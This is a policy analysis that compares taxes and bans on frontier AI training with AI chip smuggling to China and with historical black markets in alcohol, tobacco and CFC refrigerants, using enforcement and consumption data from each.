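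In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro Computer of selling $2.5 billion of Nvidia-equipped servers to a front company, which sent many of them on to China. Police arrested a co-founder of Super Micro and two colleagues in March 2026. The defendants allegedly forged documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. Prosecutors state in the indictment that $510 million of servers reached China, though Epoch AI thinks other passages imply that at least half of the $2.5 billion did.

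Days later, the authorities arrested three more people for allegedly signing false statements that 750 servers, worth about $170 million, weren't going to China. Singapore had already charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers worth $390 million. The courts may reject these allegations. By contrast, a plea deal in the case of the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

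The second-largest entry in Epoch AI's database concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and is not a criminal case. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so may be in China, in a warehouse or missing from an inventory. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, found that some of Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China, which is suggestive but doesn't establish where the chips are.

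C4ADS also searched public records for individual transactions and found 56 restricted chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes, and 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These are tiny amounts compared with 660,000 chips. C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the trade, since they include only chips named in the available documents.

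Customs officers have intercepted very few smuggled chips. Malaysia seized 72 servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026 (The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026)), and $12.2 million of servers in October (Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026)). Together, the seizures equal less than 1% of the gap in the 2024 and 2025 trade data. The October seizure also suggests that the H200 fee hadn't ended smuggling, as expected while the newer Blackwell chips were still banned.

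### Smuggling during the H20 ban

If bans lead to smuggling, it should have risen when the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025 and fallen after the restriction ended in July. At first sight, the evidence fits this. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China during those months, and Epoch AI says grey-market demand initially seemed to ease afterwards.

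But the Financial Times found that the most sought-after and widely available smuggled chip was the B200, not the H20. The B200 is a much more powerful Blackwell chip that was illegal to export to China before, during and after the H20 ban. The episode therefore shows at most that buyers who lose a legal chip turn to a better illegal one, not what happens to smuggling when a government legalises the smuggled chip itself.

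The Super Micro indictment dates the first alleged diversions of B200s to April 2025, the same month as the H20 ban. Any increase in smuggling that spring might therefore have happened because smugglers had a much better chip to sell, not because of the ban.

There is also no comparable count for the months before the ban. Epoch AI converts the reported $1 billion into about 44,000 H100-equivalents. It estimates that 480,000 were smuggled in all of 2025, an average of 120,000 a quarter, so the reported sales look like less than a typical quarter's smuggling. Reporters probably missed many sales during the ban, as they would have before it.

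Epoch AI's quarterly estimates can't reliably show whether smuggling rose during the H20 ban. For those months, Epoch AI assumes that the largest sellers could handle as many as 40,000 chips a year, because the Financial Times had found one company with sales of almost $400 million. Any increase in estimated smuggling during the ban is partly a result of assuming larger sellers than in other months.

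After the United States allowed H20 exports again, China restricted imports of the chip. Buyers never got their legal supply back, so the effect of restoring it couldn't be observed. Epoch AI doesn't know whether the grey market recovered when buyers realised the legal supply wasn't returning.

Still, the legal trade that disappeared was large. If China bought its H20s steadily over about 15 months, it imported the equivalent of 44,000 H100s every three months, which matches the reported smuggling. Smugglers likely replaced some of the missing chips, since companies that had spent $18 billion on H20s presumably still needed computing power in May. But smugglers were already selling many chips, so we can't conclude that they replaced the H20s one for one.

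### Black-market prices and the 25% fee

Smuggled chips cost more than legal ones, though the markup varies. Epoch AI thinks buyers may pay 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charges. In one reported deal, 4,800 H100s that cost $180 million sold for $230 million, a markup of 28%. In another, about 2,000 chips that cost $50 million sold for $103 million, a markup of 106%.

Even the lower markup is slightly above the 25% fee, so most Chinese companies would have little reason to buy smuggled H200s if they could buy as many as they wanted by paying the fee. The trafficking model predicts this when a tax is below the cost of evasion. If the fee had been 100%, some companies would probably still have bought from smugglers.

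The price of H200 servers in China has risen since the United States replaced its export ban with a fee. At the end of October 2026, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s. The price was about a third of that a year earlier, when American law still banned the sale. Chinese import limits, growing demand for computing power and the arrests of alleged smugglers may all have contributed to the increase.

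That price is weak evidence because it comes from one person, and EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that it was a quote rather than a confirmed sale. A university purchase in the same month included two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. At that rate, eight cards would cost about 3.5 million yuan, not counting the server's other parts.

Judging by the markups, smuggling seems to pay well. CNAS says that each of several cases from 2024 could have led to a penalty of more than $200 million. If smugglers had a 25% chance of being caught and always paid $200 million when caught, the average penalty would be $50 million, which would have just about cancelled the gross profit in both of the deals above. But CNAS says that smuggling American technology to China has rarely led to a penalty.

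BIS also had little money for enforcement. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in three reported cases, compared with an annual BIS enforcement budget of $55 million. The amount of smuggling under the ban may therefore reflect the small budget as much as how well bans work. Congress has since set aside at least $10 million for enforcing the chip controls, which is less than the value of either Malaysian seizure.

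For a government worried about Chinese frontier training, the total number of chips China gets matters as well as the number smuggled. CNAS calculated that the January 2026 rule would let China buy up to 850,000 H200s, or nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents including a chip from AMD. This is more than Epoch AI's middle estimate for all smuggling through the end of 2025. If China had accepted the chips, the fee could have ended most H200 smuggling and still left Chinese developers with much more computing power than they had obtained from smugglers.

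### Renting chips in another country

Chinese companies could train on chips without smuggling them. BIS decided in 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet wasn't an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore legally rent its Nvidia chips to a Chinese company that couldn't buy them, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains.

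In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to train AI models there and take the models home. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, says that Malaysia's government was checking the story. If the engineers rented the chips openly, this was relocation rather than evasion. Epoch AI's estimate excludes such arrangements, so it doesn't measure all the restricted computing power that Chinese companies use.

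The United States restricted this route on 19 November 2026 with a rule that BIS (2026) says should stop people from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on the chips. Sellers now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Data centres that already provide such computing power have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence unless the buyer is American-owned.

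"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the total covers all the sites an operator has linked to work as one. The threshold equals about 760 H100s. Running at full rated speed for 100 days, these could perform about 6.6×10^24 FLOP, which is more than six times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues but less than 1% of a 10^27 FLOP training run.

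A Chinese company might rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. This would work well for serving customers or running small experiments, but for one huge training run the operators would have to link their sites, and they might then lose their exemption. An operator also may not know who ultimately owns its customer. The rule is too new to know how well it works.

### What smuggled chips reveal about secret training

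China doesn't tax or ban training runs by size, so a run there on smuggled chips isn't a black-market run. The developer can announce the model, sell it and publish its parameters, and has a reason to be discreet only about the hardware.

In November 2026, researchers reported signs that Chinese AI models had been built with Blackwell chips, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Such signs can suggest which chips a developer used, but not whether it smuggled them or rented them in Malaysia, which was still legal. They also don't suggest that anyone hid a training run, since the models were available for researchers to examine.

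The number of smuggled chips is also a poor guide to the size of the largest run they could support. At full rated speed, 660,000 H100-equivalents in one place could perform 5.7×10^27 FLOP in 100 days. But many reported sellers dealt in dozens or hundreds of chips at a time. The deal for 4,800 H100s would support a run of about 4×10^25 FLOP in that time, well over the draft treaty's limit but only 4% of 10^27. A buyer could combine several orders, and nobody has published a list of who ended up with the chips in the largest alleged schemes.

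Large orders can also attract attention. A Chinese appliance company's $120 million server order was so big that Nvidia had to send staff to check the installation, but the broker went ahead with the deal anyway. The dummy equipment in the Super Micro case, if the allegations are true, was meant to defeat the same kind of check.

The smuggling figures are most relevant to a ban that one country imposes without another's help. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise. CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese websites, and reporters could phone the sellers. If China joined a ban like the one in the draft treaty, buyers would have to hide large clusters from their own government as well as from the United States. Chinese police could arrest dealers who advertised, but researchers could no longer estimate the trade by counting advertisements.

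## Alcohol and tobacco under taxes and bans

The United States collected its fee on H200s for only a few months before Nvidia stopped shipping them, too short a time to show how a tax affects a black market. Governments have taxed alcohol and tobacco for centuries, and a few have banned one or the other. The bans usually reduced consumption but left nearly all of the remaining trade to criminals. Heavy taxes also created black markets, and in Australia smugglers now supply at least half of the tobacco.

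### How much Americans drank during Prohibition

From January 1920 to December 1933, the United States banned the manufacture, transport and sale of alcoholic drinks. Bootleg sales went unreported, so economists have to infer consumption from its effects. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) uses deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism, hospital admissions for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness. It measures how each moved with recorded alcohol consumption before and after the ban, then uses those relationships to estimate consumption during the ban.

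"Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition" found that drinking fell to about 30% of its earlier level when the US ban began, then climbed back to between 60% and 70% over the next several years. Drinking stayed at almost the same level just after repeal, and returned to roughly its pre-ban level during the following decade.

Bootleggers presumably needed those first years to buy stills, find routes across the border and learn whom to bribe. A ban on training runs might also work best at the start, before anyone has had time to collect chips in secret.

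Miron and Zwiebel's indicators of alcohol consumption all have faults. A heavy drinker who stops may recover from liver damage quickly, but someone who starts drinking heavily may not die of cirrhosis for decades, so cirrhosis deaths reflect a fall in drinking sooner than a rise. Arrests depend on how keen the police are to make them. Doctors recorded some deaths from poisonous liquor as deaths from alcoholism, which makes consumption look higher than it was.

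Drinking was probably already falling when the national ban began in 1920, because many states had banned alcohol and wartime rules had restricted brewing and distilling. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that the state bans had very little effect on cirrhosis, and that federal measures before 1920 may have contributed to its early decline. It estimated that the national ban reduced cirrhosis by 10% to 20%. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that the ban had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it.

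Miron suggested three possible reasons. Drinkers may not have cared much about the price, the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or prices may not have risen much because bootleggers could evade the law cheaply. He thought the data gave some support to the third.

The economist Irving Fisher, who supported the ban, collected prices that suggest otherwise. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes prohibition, his figures show that the price of beer rose by more than 700%, brandy by 433% and spirits by 270%. At the elasticity of −0.5 that Becker and colleagues used for drugs, a 270% increase would cut consumption to about 52% of its old level. An increase of about 137% would cut it to 65%, the middle of Miron and Zwiebel's range for the later years. Fisher's prices may be too high, or drinkers may have been less sensitive to price than drug users.

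It still seems most likely that alcohol consumption fell steeply under Prohibition and then partly recovered. The lasting reduction was probably between 10% and 40%.

### Who replaced the brewers and distillers

Most legal brewers and distillers closed or turned to other products, such as soft drinks and malt syrup. Bootleggers smuggled liquor from Canada and the Caribbean, ran secret stills and stole industrial alcohol. Some exploited the law's exemptions. George Remus, a lawyer, bought distilleries and drug companies so he could legally withdraw medicinal whiskey, then had his own men hijack the deliveries. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows exceptions for work such as medical technology. A dishonest developer could similarly abuse one by getting approval for a medical model and training something else.

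The federal government began enforcing Prohibition with about 1,500 agents for a country of more than 100 million people, and bootleggers could afford to bribe them. In 1931, prosecutors convicted Al Capone, the most famous bootlegger, of evading income tax. They could prove that he had spent money he never declared, while few witnesses dared to testify about his liquor. Investigators might also find it easier to prove that an AI developer had unexplained bills for chips and electricity than to prove what it had trained, under either a tax or a ban.

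Illegal suppliers preferred spirits to beer because a barrel of spirits contains much more alcohol and is no harder to hide. According to Fisher's figures, the price of spirits relative to beer fell by more than half under the ban. The Cato Institute reports that people drank more spirits in total than before the ban.

The need to hide training runs mostly pushes developers the other way, towards smaller runs and weaker models. But a ban would also reward anyone who found a way to train a more capable model on fewer chips, and others could copy the method.

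Prohibition may also have led to more murders. Miron (1999), in *Violence and the U.S. Prohibition of Drugs and Alcohol*, found that the homicide rate rose when the government enforced its alcohol and drug bans more strictly, even after he controlled for the age of the population, imprisonment, the economy, guns and the death penalty. The economist Emily Owens later compared states as they adopted and dropped alcohol bans, and concluded that changes in the population explained most of the trend in crime. Even if Miron is right, his finding may not apply to AI, because bootleggers fought over customers and territory, and a developer who keeps a secret model for its own use has no customers or territory to fight over.

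### Moonshine after repeal

Repeal replaced the national ban with taxes and licences. In *Toward Liquor Control* (1933), a guide for the states, Raymond Fosdick and Albert Scott advised keeping taxes low at first so that legal sellers could undercut the bootleggers. The same reasoning appears in the theory of illegal markets, where a tax has to stay below the cost of evasion.

The repeal of Prohibition largely worked. Most of the trade moved from criminals to legal firms, but Miron and Zwiebel estimate that people drank no more just after repeal than just before. This is probably the best historical evidence for taxing a good instead of banning it, though the Depression may have held down drinking by leaving people with little money for it.

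Illegal distilling continued on a smaller scale. Federal agents were still seizing thousands of stills a year in the 1950s, by which time Congress had raised the tax on a gallon of spirits from $2 to $10.50. Some of those distillers were evading bans as well as the tax, because they supplied customers in Mississippi and in the many counties elsewhere in the South that still prohibited alcohol.

### Cigarettes on the wrong side of a border

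Taxes alone can support a large black market in cigarettes. The National Research Council's *Understanding the U.S. Illicit Tobacco Market* (2015) estimates that 8.5% to 21% of the U.S. market was illicit, or 1.24 to 2.91 billion packs a year. These sales cost states and cities $2.95 billion to $6.92 billion in tax, or about $2.38 a pack.

Much of this smuggling needs little skill. At the time, Virginia taxed cigarettes at 30 cents a pack, while New York City and New York State together charged $5.85. Anyone who drove 6,000 packs from Virginia to New York City in a van avoided more than $33,000 in tax.

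Canada's federal and provincial governments raised cigarette taxes steeply in the 1980s and early 1990s. Canadian manufacturers then exported huge numbers of cigarettes to the United States, where few people smoked Canadian brands, and smugglers carried them back untaxed. By 1993, smuggled cigarettes made up perhaps 30% of the Canadian market.

In February 1994 Canada's federal government cut its tobacco tax by C$5 a carton and offered to match larger cuts by the provinces. Five provinces did so, and prices in Ontario and Quebec fell by about half. Smuggling shrank quickly. But Vivian Hamilton and colleagues found in 1997 that smoking declined more slowly in the provinces that had cut their taxes than in those that hadn't. Canada had reduced evasion partly by weakening the tax's effect on smoking.

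In 1992 Canada had taxed cigarette exports, which made it much less profitable to export cigarettes and smuggle them back in. Exports dropped sharply, but the government withdrew the tax within months after the industry objected. Three large manufacturers later admitted offences connected with the smuggling and paid about C$1.7 billion in fines and settlements. Manufacturers earn as much from cigarettes that are later smuggled as from any others, so having only a few manufacturers helps a government only if it holds them responsible for where their products go.

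### Australia's black market

Australia more than doubled its tobacco tax between 2017 and 2025. A typical pack of 20 now costs A$42.99, of which A$30.57 is tobacco tax, according to Clearing the Air's *Australian Senate committee calls for wider legal vape sales* (2026). Smugglers can charge far less and still make a large profit.

For years, Australian officials thought the illicit tobacco market was much smaller than it was. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) estimates its size by adding up what it knows about each smuggling route. Its *Latest estimates and findings for the tobacco tax gap* (2025) put the illicit share of tobacco at about 25% in 2023–24. The ATO's *Reliability of the tobacco tax gap estimate* (2025), published the same day, warned people not to rely on that figure. Researchers had found traces of tobacco leaf in sewage that pointed to a much larger market.

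By then the government had appointed a commissioner to study the illegal trade. The *Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner Report 2024-25* (ITEC Commissioner, 2025) compares the tobacco Australians probably consumed with the amount importers declared. Legal imports came to 3,975 tonnes in 2024–25. The illegal trade supplied about 3,900 tonnes, or half the market, if smoking had kept falling at its earlier pace, and nearly 6,000 tonnes, or 60%, if smoking had risen.

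The newest official figures come from an article released in June 2026 with the ABS's *Australian National Accounts* (2026). Government statisticians compared nicotine measured in sewage with legal sales. They estimated that the illicit share of all nicotine rose from 12% in 2017 to 80% in 2025, Shteyman reports in *New data lights up enormity of tobacco black market*. The estimate includes vapes, and the method also picks up nicotine patches and gum. Cancer Council Australia stresses in *New ABS estimates on illicit nicotine show urgent enforcement crackdown and scale-up* (2026) that the figures are experimental. The Coalition Taskforce to Tackle Illegal Tobacco's *The Illicit Tobacco Crisis in Australia*, an opposition document, gives the statisticians' estimate as 69% on the commissioner's narrower definition.

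Tobacco companies have often paid for estimates of smuggling, and high estimates help them argue against tobacco taxes. MacroBusiness' *Aussies pay the price for tax policy failure* (2025) cites industry sources for an illicit share of 61% in 2025, but the official figure is now even higher, at 69%. It isn't always clear who paid for a report. Philip Morris Limited (2026) told the New South Wales parliament that none of its companies had been involved in commissioning a February 2026 Oxford Economics report on the illicit market.

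| Estimate | Period | Illicit share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax office | 2023–24 | 25% | Tobacco |
| ITEC Commissioner | 2024–25 | 50% to 60% | Tobacco |
| Industry sources | 2025 | 61% | Tobacco |
| Government statisticians | 2025 | 80% | All nicotine, including vapes |

The kind of violence people associate with Prohibition has also occurred under this tax. The ITEC Commissioner lists murders, extortion and arson linked to the trade in illegal tobacco and vapes. Some grocers now pay much more for insurance because their shops are near tobacconists.

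The evidence on whether Australians are smoking less is mixed. In a government survey, daily smoking among people aged 14 and over fell from 8.3% in 2022–23 to 5.6% in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Australian smoking rate fell to new low in 2025* (2026). The Australian Department of Health's *Australia's smoking rates declining* puts the drop at 500,000 daily smokers. But the sewage data show that total nicotine consumption rose by 40% between 2017 and 2025 while the population grew by 14%, so consumption per person rose by about 23%. The ACIC, the country's criminal intelligence agency, found a 4% rise in nicotine consumption in the year to August 2025.

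Vaping explains some of the difference, and the survey may miss some smoking. Only 34% of smokers said they had recently used illicit tobacco. To have consumed half of all tobacco, they would have to smoke, on average, about twice as much as smokers who bought only legal cigarettes. It seems more likely that some people didn't admit to buying illegal tobacco or didn't know they had.

### A heavy tax and a near-ban in the same country

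Since July 2024 Australia has allowed only pharmacies to sell vapes. Legal vapes must be reusable, come in plain packaging and taste of tobacco, mint or menthol. These rules come close to banning the products most vapers want.

The ITEC Commissioner estimated the illicit share of vapes from a survey of 4,000 nicotine users in March 2025. Disposable vapes, fruit flavours and anything bought outside a pharmacy counted as illicit. The estimate was 95.7%, compared with 50% to 60% for tobacco, which is heavily taxed.

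The comparison is useful because the same agencies police both products, but it is imperfect. Traders had built up large stocks of vapes before the rules changed, and illegal sales were common even earlier. The Commissioner also doesn't think price drives the illegal trade in vapes, because the legal ones are so different. A cheaper legal vape wouldn't satisfy someone who wants a flavour that no pharmacy may sell, just as permission to train a small model wouldn't satisfy a developer who wants a large one.

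Daily vaping barely changed under the new rules. It was 3.5% in 2022–23 and 3.6% in 2025, though fewer people vaped occasionally.

### Enforcement and corruption

Cigarette smuggling depends on more than taxes. Luk Joossens and colleagues estimated in 2009 that the illicit share of cigarettes was 16.8% in low-income countries and 9.8% in high-income ones, although cigarettes cost much more in high-income countries. The National Research Council notes that corruption, weak border controls and the ease of doing business in a country also contribute to smuggling.

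Britain kept its taxes high and still cut the illicit share of cigarettes from about a fifth in 2000 to about a tenth in 2012. It hired more customs officers, installed scanners at ports and put pressure on manufacturers. In South Africa the illicit share rose from about 5% in 2009 to about a third in 2017, though the government raised the tax only modestly. During those years the tax service lost many of its experienced investigators, and an official inquiry later blamed the service's leadership for severely damaging it.

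Australian agencies seized a record 2,244 tonnes of illicit tobacco in 2024–25, more than four times as much as in 2016–17. By the ITEC Commissioner's estimates, that was between 27% and 37% of all the illicit tobacco that suppliers tried to sell. The tax office's lower estimate of the market implies that officials seized half of the illicit tobacco in 2023–24. Officials who underestimate the size of a black market, whether in tobacco or smuggled chips, will overestimate the share they seize.

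Even a seizure rate of 37% does little to deter smugglers, because cigarettes are cheap to make. Suppose it costs A$3 to make, ship and hide a pack. With 37% of packs seized, smugglers lose about 0.58 packs for every one they sell, which raises the cost of each pack sold to only A$4.74. To raise this to the legal price of A$42.99, the government would also have to impose a penalty of about A$66 on every seized pack. That is A$33 million for a shipping container of half a million packs, whereas the average on-the-spot fine for illegal tobacco and vapes was A$15,386.

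The ITEC Commissioner thinks that criminals choose tobacco partly because the penalties are lower than for drugs. Courts and inspectors imposed A$27.6 million in fines in 2024–25, less than 1% of the estimated profit from illicit tobacco alone. That profit was an estimated A$4.1 billion to A$6.9 billion, a little over half of the tax that smugglers evaded. Customers presumably got most of the rest through lower prices.

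In September 2026 a Senate committee recommended freezing the tobacco tax until the black market shrinks, and asked for an independent review of whether to cut it. Government and Green senators disputed the case for an immediate cut, while the opposition has promised a large one. In an article on the research group Economics for Health's page *Cutting the Tobacco Excise Won't Stop the Illegal Trade* (2026), Isabel Meciar, Cheneal Puljević and Coral Gartner argue that other countries have solved the problem of the black market differently.

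A forecast paid for by Ritchies IGA, a supermarket chain, and reported in a press release on Medianet found that returning the tobacco tax to its 2019 level, with stronger enforcement, would reduce the illicit share from 64% to 37.1% and consumption of illicit tobacco by 46.8%. If both figures start from the same year, total consumption would fall by about 8%. Cheaper legal cigarettes wouldn't make people smoke less, so the forecast must depend heavily on enforcement or on smoking declining anyway.

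Some early evidence suggests that enforcement alone can reduce evasion. The assistant customs minister, Julian Hill, told Shteyman that smokers seem to be returning to legal shops in states such as Queensland, which can close illegal shops and penalise their landlords. Hill has an interest in saying so, but his account fits the British experience.

### South Africa bans tobacco for five months

South Africa banned tobacco sales from 27 March to 17 August 2020 as part of its response to Covid. Corné van Walbeek, Samantha Filby and Kirsten van der Zee of the University of Cape Town surveyed smokers twice during the ban. Their paper *Lighting up the illicit market* (2020) reports the first survey, which was conducted online with about 12,000 smokers, mostly in early May. For the second, they recruited 23,631 smokers through Facebook in June.

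| | First survey | June survey |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers who had quit | 16% | 9% |
| Continuing smokers who had bought cigarettes during the ban | About 90% | 93% |
| Average price increase | 90% | 250% |

About 85% of the smokers in the June survey had therefore kept smoking and bought illegal cigarettes, paying on average three and a half times the old price.

The people who answered were volunteers with internet access, so they didn't represent all South African smokers. Poorer smokers, who would have struggled most with the higher prices, were probably underrepresented. The survey also counted buyers, many of whom may have bought fewer cigarettes than before. If the elasticity of demand was −0.5, a 250% price increase would have cut the number of cigarettes sold by about 47%, even though only 9% of smokers had quit.

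The black market remained after legal sales resumed. Researchers at the same university estimated the illicit share at 58% in 2022, compared with about a third in 2017. The ban had given illegal suppliers nearly five months without legal competition, and smokers had found new sellers and tried new brands. The ban can't explain the whole increase, because the illegal trade was already growing and enforcement was still weak. But a temporary ban on training runs could have a similar effect. A developer that had paid for a hidden data centre might keep using it after the government replaced the ban with a tax.

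### Seventeen years without legal tobacco shops in Bhutan

Bhutan banned the sale of tobacco in December 2004. People could still import small amounts for their own use if they paid duty, but many bought tobacco smuggled from India instead. A 2010 law introduced long prison sentences, and in 2011 a court gave a young monk three years for possessing 72 packets of chewing tobacco worth a few dollars. After a public outcry, parliament softened the law the next year. In a national health survey in 2014, about a quarter of adults still used tobacco.

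Bhutan ended its ban on tobacco sales because the government feared that smugglers would bring in Covid. The country had closed its border with India in 2020 to keep the virus out, and black-market tobacco prices rose steeply, but smugglers kept crossing. The government first sold tobacco through state-owned shops and then, in 2021, made private sales legal again.

### Illicit share and total consumption

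A ban makes every remaining sale illegal, so the illicit share is close to 100% whether the ban fails completely or eliminates 99% of consumption. The share can be used to judge how well a tax works, but not whether a ban works better.

The amount of illegal trade is a fairer comparison. Suppose people would buy 100 units of a good if it were legal and untaxed. A heavy tax reduces this to 90 units, of which smugglers supply 55%, or 49.5 units. A ban that reduces consumption to 30 units, as Miron and Zwiebel estimated for the start of Prohibition, leads to less illegal trade than the tax, but it leads to more if consumption then recovers to 65 units. A ban leads to less illegal trade when people consume less in total under the ban than they would buy from smugglers under the tax.

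Total consumption matters more for the harm done by alcohol or tobacco itself. Even after the recovery, people consume 65 units under the ban, compared with 90 under the tax. The tax therefore leads to less evasion but more drinking or smoking.

| Case | Policy | Illicit share | Effect on consumption, or recent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| American alcohol, start of Prohibition | Ban | Nearly all | Down about 70% |
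| American alcohol, later Prohibition | Ban | Nearly all | Down 30% to 40% |
| South African tobacco, June 2020 | Ban | Nearly all | 9% of surveyed smokers quit, and others probably cut down |
| Australian vapes, 2024–25 | Pharmacy sales only | 95.7% | Daily use steady |
| Australian tobacco, 2024–25 | Very high tax | 50% to 60% | Fewer daily smokers, but more nicotine per person |
| American cigarettes, 2015 | Taxes that vary by state | 8.5% to 21% | Long-term decline |

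The percentages for early Prohibition probably overstate the ban's effect, since they include some of the decline that had begun before 1920. Even so, the table suggests that bans can reduce consumption substantially, and that most of the illegal trade under a ban would disappear under a moderate tax. The table gives much less support to a very high tax. Australia's tax has produced a black market about as large as the legal one, and the government expects to collect just over A$2 billion a year from it by 2030, down from more than A$16 billion in 2020.

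### Smokers, drinkers and AI developers

Australia has more than a million daily smokers, and inspectors can't watch them all. But there are so few frontier developers that a government could assign a team of inspectors to each for less than many countries spend on policing tobacco.

Addiction also makes bans on tobacco and alcohol harder to enforce. Many South African smokers paid three and a half times the usual price because they found it so hard to stop. AI companies could be just as insensitive to price if they fear that a rival will overtake them. But while a smoker's craving does not weaken when other smokers quit, a ban can reduce a company's fear of being overtaken. If a developer can see that its rivals have stopped, it has less reason to continue.

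Seizures would also cost a developer far more than they cost a tobacco smuggler. At Australia's seizure rate, a smuggler loses only A$1.74 for each pack sold. A developer that lost chips at the same rate while assembling a cluster of 10,000 H100s would have to spend about $180 million extra.

A smuggler can hide cigarettes in an ordinary van, but 10,000 H100s are harder to hide. In this respect, frontier training is more like making an industrial chemical that requires a large plant and has few producers.

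A finished model, though, is far easier to hide than a barrel of whiskey. Bootleggers had to keep producing and delivering, and each delivery gave the police another chance to catch them. A developer has to hide the training run for only a few months and can then copy the model onto a few hard drives.

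## Refrigerants that were taxed and then banned

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that once cooled most refrigerators and cars, resemble frontier compute more than alcohol or tobacco do, because they were an industrial input that a few companies made in large plants. The United States began taxing them in 1990, and rich countries ended almost all production by 1996. Smugglers brought in thousands of tonnes a year, but the treaty that banned CFCs achieved its aim.

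### A treaty and a tax

From the 1930s, CFCs replaced more dangerous refrigerants such as ammonia. By the late 1980s the world used about 1.1 million tonnes a year (Welch 2017, *HFC Smuggling*). In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina had suggested that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

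The Montreal Protocol, a treaty signed in 1987, set a timetable for phasing out CFCs (Pasfield and Paeffgen, 2013, *How to Enforce a Carbon Tax*). Rich countries froze CFC production in 1989, cut it by 75% by 1994 and ended it by 1996, with a few exceptions. Developing countries had until 2010. The treaty didn't ban the use of CFCs, so people could keep refilling old equipment with stockpiled or recycled gas.

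The American tax started at $1.37 a pound, reached $5.35 in 1995 and rose by 45 cents a year after that. The rate was generally higher for chemicals that destroyed more ozone. Companies reported selling or using 375 million pounds of taxed chemicals in 1993 and 135 million in 1995 (Boroshok, *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995*). Hoerner credits the tax with cutting production well beyond what the treaty required. It's hard to say how much of the fall the tax caused, because production quotas were shrinking at the same time.

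### Smugglers who barely had to hide

American officials were slow to notice the smuggling because each agency had only part of the information. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checked the companies permitted to import CFCs, but didn't know that others were importing them too. Customs officers knew who the importers were, but hadn't heard of the phase-out. Pasfield and Paeffgen report that this began to change when a customs inspector in Miami had her car's air conditioning replaced, became alarmed at how much CFC was coming through her port, and called the EPA. A tax office and an AI regulator could miss evasion in the same way if one held the cloud bills and the other held the list of approved training runs.

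Once officials started looking, smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled. *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, reports that in 1995 a British company obtained a European licence to import 2,000 tonnes of recycled CFCs from Russia, which was still making new CFCs and had no incentives for recovering old ones. A Chinese trader told the group's investigators that he could make new gas less pure so that it would pass as recycled.

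Other smugglers claimed their cargo was only passing through the country. A Florida shipping company brought in more than 3,000 tonnes of CFCs and declared in its paperwork that it had re-exported them. A court sentenced its manager to five years in prison.

If a ban on training runs left existing models legal, a developer could exploit a similar loophole by training a new model in secret and claiming that it was an old one, or a slightly improved copy of one. The European Union later banned most sales and uses of CFCs as well as their production, which made it harder to pass off new gas as old. A ban on training could likewise forbid companies from selling any model whose origin they can't document.

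The tax made some smuggled gas easier to recognise, because no honest seller could charge less than the tax. An EPA official warned buyers to avoid refrigerant priced below the tax, then $4.35 a pound, according to ACHR News' *Glancing Back CFCs Go to Washington*. Similarly, a cloud company that offered large training runs for less than the tax on them would reveal that it was evading the tax.

### Unpaid tax and scarcity

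Smugglers profited both from evading the tax and from the shortage that the phase-out created. Comparing prices before and after American production ended gives a rough idea of how much they gained from each.

| Per pound of CFC | September 1995 | January 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Price abroad | $2.33 | About $2 |
| Price in the United States | $8.07 | $13 to $20 |
| Difference | $5.73 | $11 to $18 |
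| American tax | $5.35 | $6.25 |
| Tax as a share of the difference | 93% | 35% to 57% |

The earlier prices come from the Roanoke Times, which reported that a 30-pound cylinder cost $70 in Europe and $242 in the United States. The later ones are black-market prices from the Minnesota Daily.

In 1995 the unpaid tax accounted for nearly all of the difference. After production ended, smuggling became two to three times as profitable per pound, and scarcity accounted for roughly half or more of the difference.

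Even these shares probably overstate the effect of the tax after the ban. Boroshok explains that a limit on production raises the price with or without a tax, and that the tax then takes money producers would otherwise have kept. By 1997 the legal supply consisted mostly of stockpiles and recycled gas. If Congress had abolished the tax, drivers would probably have paid much the same for CFCs, and smuggling would have been about as profitable.

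The tax mattered more in 1995. DuPont, the largest American producer, chose to make fewer CFCs than its quota allowed because smuggled gas had pushed the price so low. The quota was therefore no longer keeping legal gas expensive.

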